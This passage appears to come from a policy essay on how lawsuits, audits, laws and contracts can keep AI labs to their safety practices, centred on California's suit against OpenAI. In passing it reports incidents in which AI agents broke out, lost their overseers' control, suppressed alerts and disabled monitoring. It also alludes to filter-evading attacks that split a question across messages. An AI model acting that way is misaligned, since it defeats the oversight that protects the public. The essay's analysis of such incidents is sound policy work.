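California sued OpenAI on the day OpenAI announced its assessors. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the break-in "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI broke unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community. No court has ruled on either claim.

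The fines may be small. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and according to its complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times. If a judge counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, about the value of the model use OpenAI gave its investigators for six days' work. The state could count violations in ways that produce a much larger sum. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

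A court order would matter more for lasting change. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. OpenAI announced both in August but could drop either at any time. If a judge ordered them or a settlement required them, OpenAI would have to go back to the court before dropping them. As with the police departments, the result would depend on who checked compliance and for how long.

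According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major lab has identified. He also listed what OpenAI had done since July, including publishing the independent report. He has a point about the other labs, because an order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic, which has disclosed break-ins by its own models.

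### Contracts that somebody else can enforce

An agreement already gave state officials some hold over OpenAI. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let the company restructure after it accepted conditions, including that its Safety and Security Committee keep the power to halt releases. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning over the restructuring, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that the committee formally requested a delay twice and met no pushback.

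The two delays are better evidence that the committee can restrain the company than a policy clause would be. But Not For Private Gain complains that few details are public about when or why the committee acted, and doubts that the nonprofit parent oversees the company as independently as the agreements intended. The committee also had its power before the restructuring, so we can't credit the agreements with both delays, though they may make that power harder to remove.

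A large customer could use a purchase contract in a similar way. For example, a hospital group might buy a chatbot from a lab that has agreed to test every new version for split-up questions. The contract could require a short statement each quarter that the lab had run the tests on the current version, and let the hospitals cancel if it hadn't. Unlike a journalist who has moved on to another story, the hospitals would have a continuing reason to read the statement. But they would mostly care about harm to themselves, and few customers would pay to protect the public from a danger in the lab's training.

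### What the Accord and the laws require

The main public commitments and laws differ considerably in how directly they affect a lab's daily work. The table describes the two California audit bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, as introduced in 2025.

| Measure | What it asks for | How it bears on a safety practice |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Internal controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee | It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it |
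| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Large developers publish a safety framework, comply with it, and explain major changes within 30 days | The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers publish their safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours | A new state office oversees developers, and fines reach $3 million for repeated violations |
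| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | An auditor could check each year whether the practice still runs |
| California SB 813 | The state designates private bodies that can certify developers, who gain some protection in injury lawsuits | A lab has a reason to stay certified, but it can choose not to take part |
| California AB 1405 | A public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct | It covers the auditors' conduct and does not make a lab hire one |
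| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and impose fines |

The Accord is the easiest of these to satisfy on paper, because a lab chooses its own evaluator and, under the published wording, could meet the promise with a narrow review that skips its weakest practice. It still gives an employee something to cite when a colleague asks why outsiders are in the building. OpenAI cited the Accord in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

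SB 53 could do more to keep a practice going, because it requires a lab to comply with its own published framework. If the framework promises a test for split-up questions before every major release, California can ask whether the lab ran it. A lab could avoid this by publishing a vaguer framework. The law requires the lab to explain such a change publicly but doesn't prevent it. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* notes that OpenAI is rewriting its framework without the preparedness team, which was responsible for the old one. Outsiders who want legal backing for a practice should read the new version closely and ask who is responsible for each promise in it.

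The European rules carry the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order it to restrict or withdraw a model. A code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed also calls for outside evaluators, though a developer can go without them if it can't find qualified ones or if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe. These powers mostly concern models on the European market and give the Commission less control over how a lab handles a model it never releases, such as the one behind most of the activity in July.

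Illinois' yearly audits come closest to the repeated checks that a lasting practice needs. But they start in 2028, so a practice that a lab adopts in late 2026 has to last more than a year before the first audit. Their effect will also depend heavily on whether the auditors look beyond documents.

### Would compulsory audits make labs less candid?

One harm that critics expect from compulsory audits is box-ticking. An auditor with 30 days and a list of requirements will look for documents, so the lab's engineers will spend time writing them and have less time to test models. Compulsory audits can also be inaccurate, as in Gujarat, where pollution auditors reported false readings for years.

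The other worry is that people will stop writing down bad news. California's lawsuit makes this somewhat more plausible, because its figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI. According to the Associated Press, Bonta also cited OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A lawyer at another lab who read the complaint could advise her colleagues to investigate less, or at least not to write down the results. METR and Redwood had the same concern about deterring labs when they edited their report in August, long before anyone sued.

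Voluntary arrangements haven't produced full candour. OpenAI, for example, decided which questions the investigators could ask and which findings they could publish. If the law requires every lab to report serious incidents within 72 hours, honest labs are no longer the only ones that get embarrassing headlines. That should reduce the disadvantage of being candid, as long as regulators catch some of the labs that stay silent.

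Other industries also protect people who report problems. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes to prevent more of them. Nobody can use its conclusions about the cause as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but victims can still sue using the underlying facts. Pilots who report an accidental breach of the rules to NASA's confidential system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The environmental programme that Short and Toffel studied similarly rewards prompt reports. An AI law could keep an investigator's analysis out of lawsuits for damages while leaving the lab liable for the harm.

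Better audits can reduce box-ticking too. Many cloud companies buy a security audit called SOC 2, which comes in two types. In the first, the auditor checks whether the company has suitable controls on a particular day. In the second, the auditor tests whether those controls worked over a period, often six months or a year. Illinois's audits could be much more useful if they were of the second type, with log checks and unannounced tests. Changing who chooses and pays the auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat, might also help.

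The objection is therefore strongest against an audit that examines paperwork and sends its results straight to a prosecutor. It is much weaker against one that tests whether controls work and gives labs some credit for reporting their own failures. A prosecutor should still be able to act when a lab ignores repeated warnings, because a lab that faces no penalty has little reason to keep its promises when doing so becomes expensive.

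### Choosing a lever

The right kind of pressure depends on how far the change has progressed. Publicity can get a lab's attention within days, but journalists lose interest and the lab may fix only what they reported. Laws take years to pass and are better for protecting a practice that already works than for creating a new one. The table applies this to the suite of split-up questions.

| Stage | Most suitable lever | How to use it | Main risk |
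|---|---|---|---|
| The lab ignores the finding | Publicity that names the lab | Publish the share of questions that get through, without the recipe for the attack, and announce a date for a retest | The lab blocks those questions and nothing else |
| The lab is choosing a remedy | A private deadline in the outsiders' contract | Ask for a written decision and leave the design to lab staff | A public threat at this point gets a hasty promise |
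| The practice is new | A return visit that the contract guarantees | Retest after the next major release and publish the result | The lab prepares for the visit and relaxes afterwards |
| The practice is routine | The lab's published framework, with a law or a customer's contract behind it | Have an auditor compare releases with test runs every year | The lab words the promise too vaguely to check |
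| The practice has lapsed more than once | A regulator's order or a court settlement | Keep a monitor in place through several releases, and check again years later | The practice ends when the monitor leaves |

A public incident can move a lab through the first two stages in a few weeks. Outsiders can't choose when one happens, but they can have a specific request ready. METR did in July 2026, and it got six of its questions into the agreement but nothing on remedies. A red team with an unanswered recommendation should keep it up to date and note who would have to approve it, so the team can resend it as soon as the lab wants something to announce.

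When a law or court order requires a practice, it should state the practice's purpose and the evidence the lab must produce. An order to repeat the nine-message attack before every release would still bind the lab after attackers had switched to other methods. If the order instead required the lab to show that its filter resists current attacks, including some from people outside the company, the engineers could replace old tests without asking a judge.
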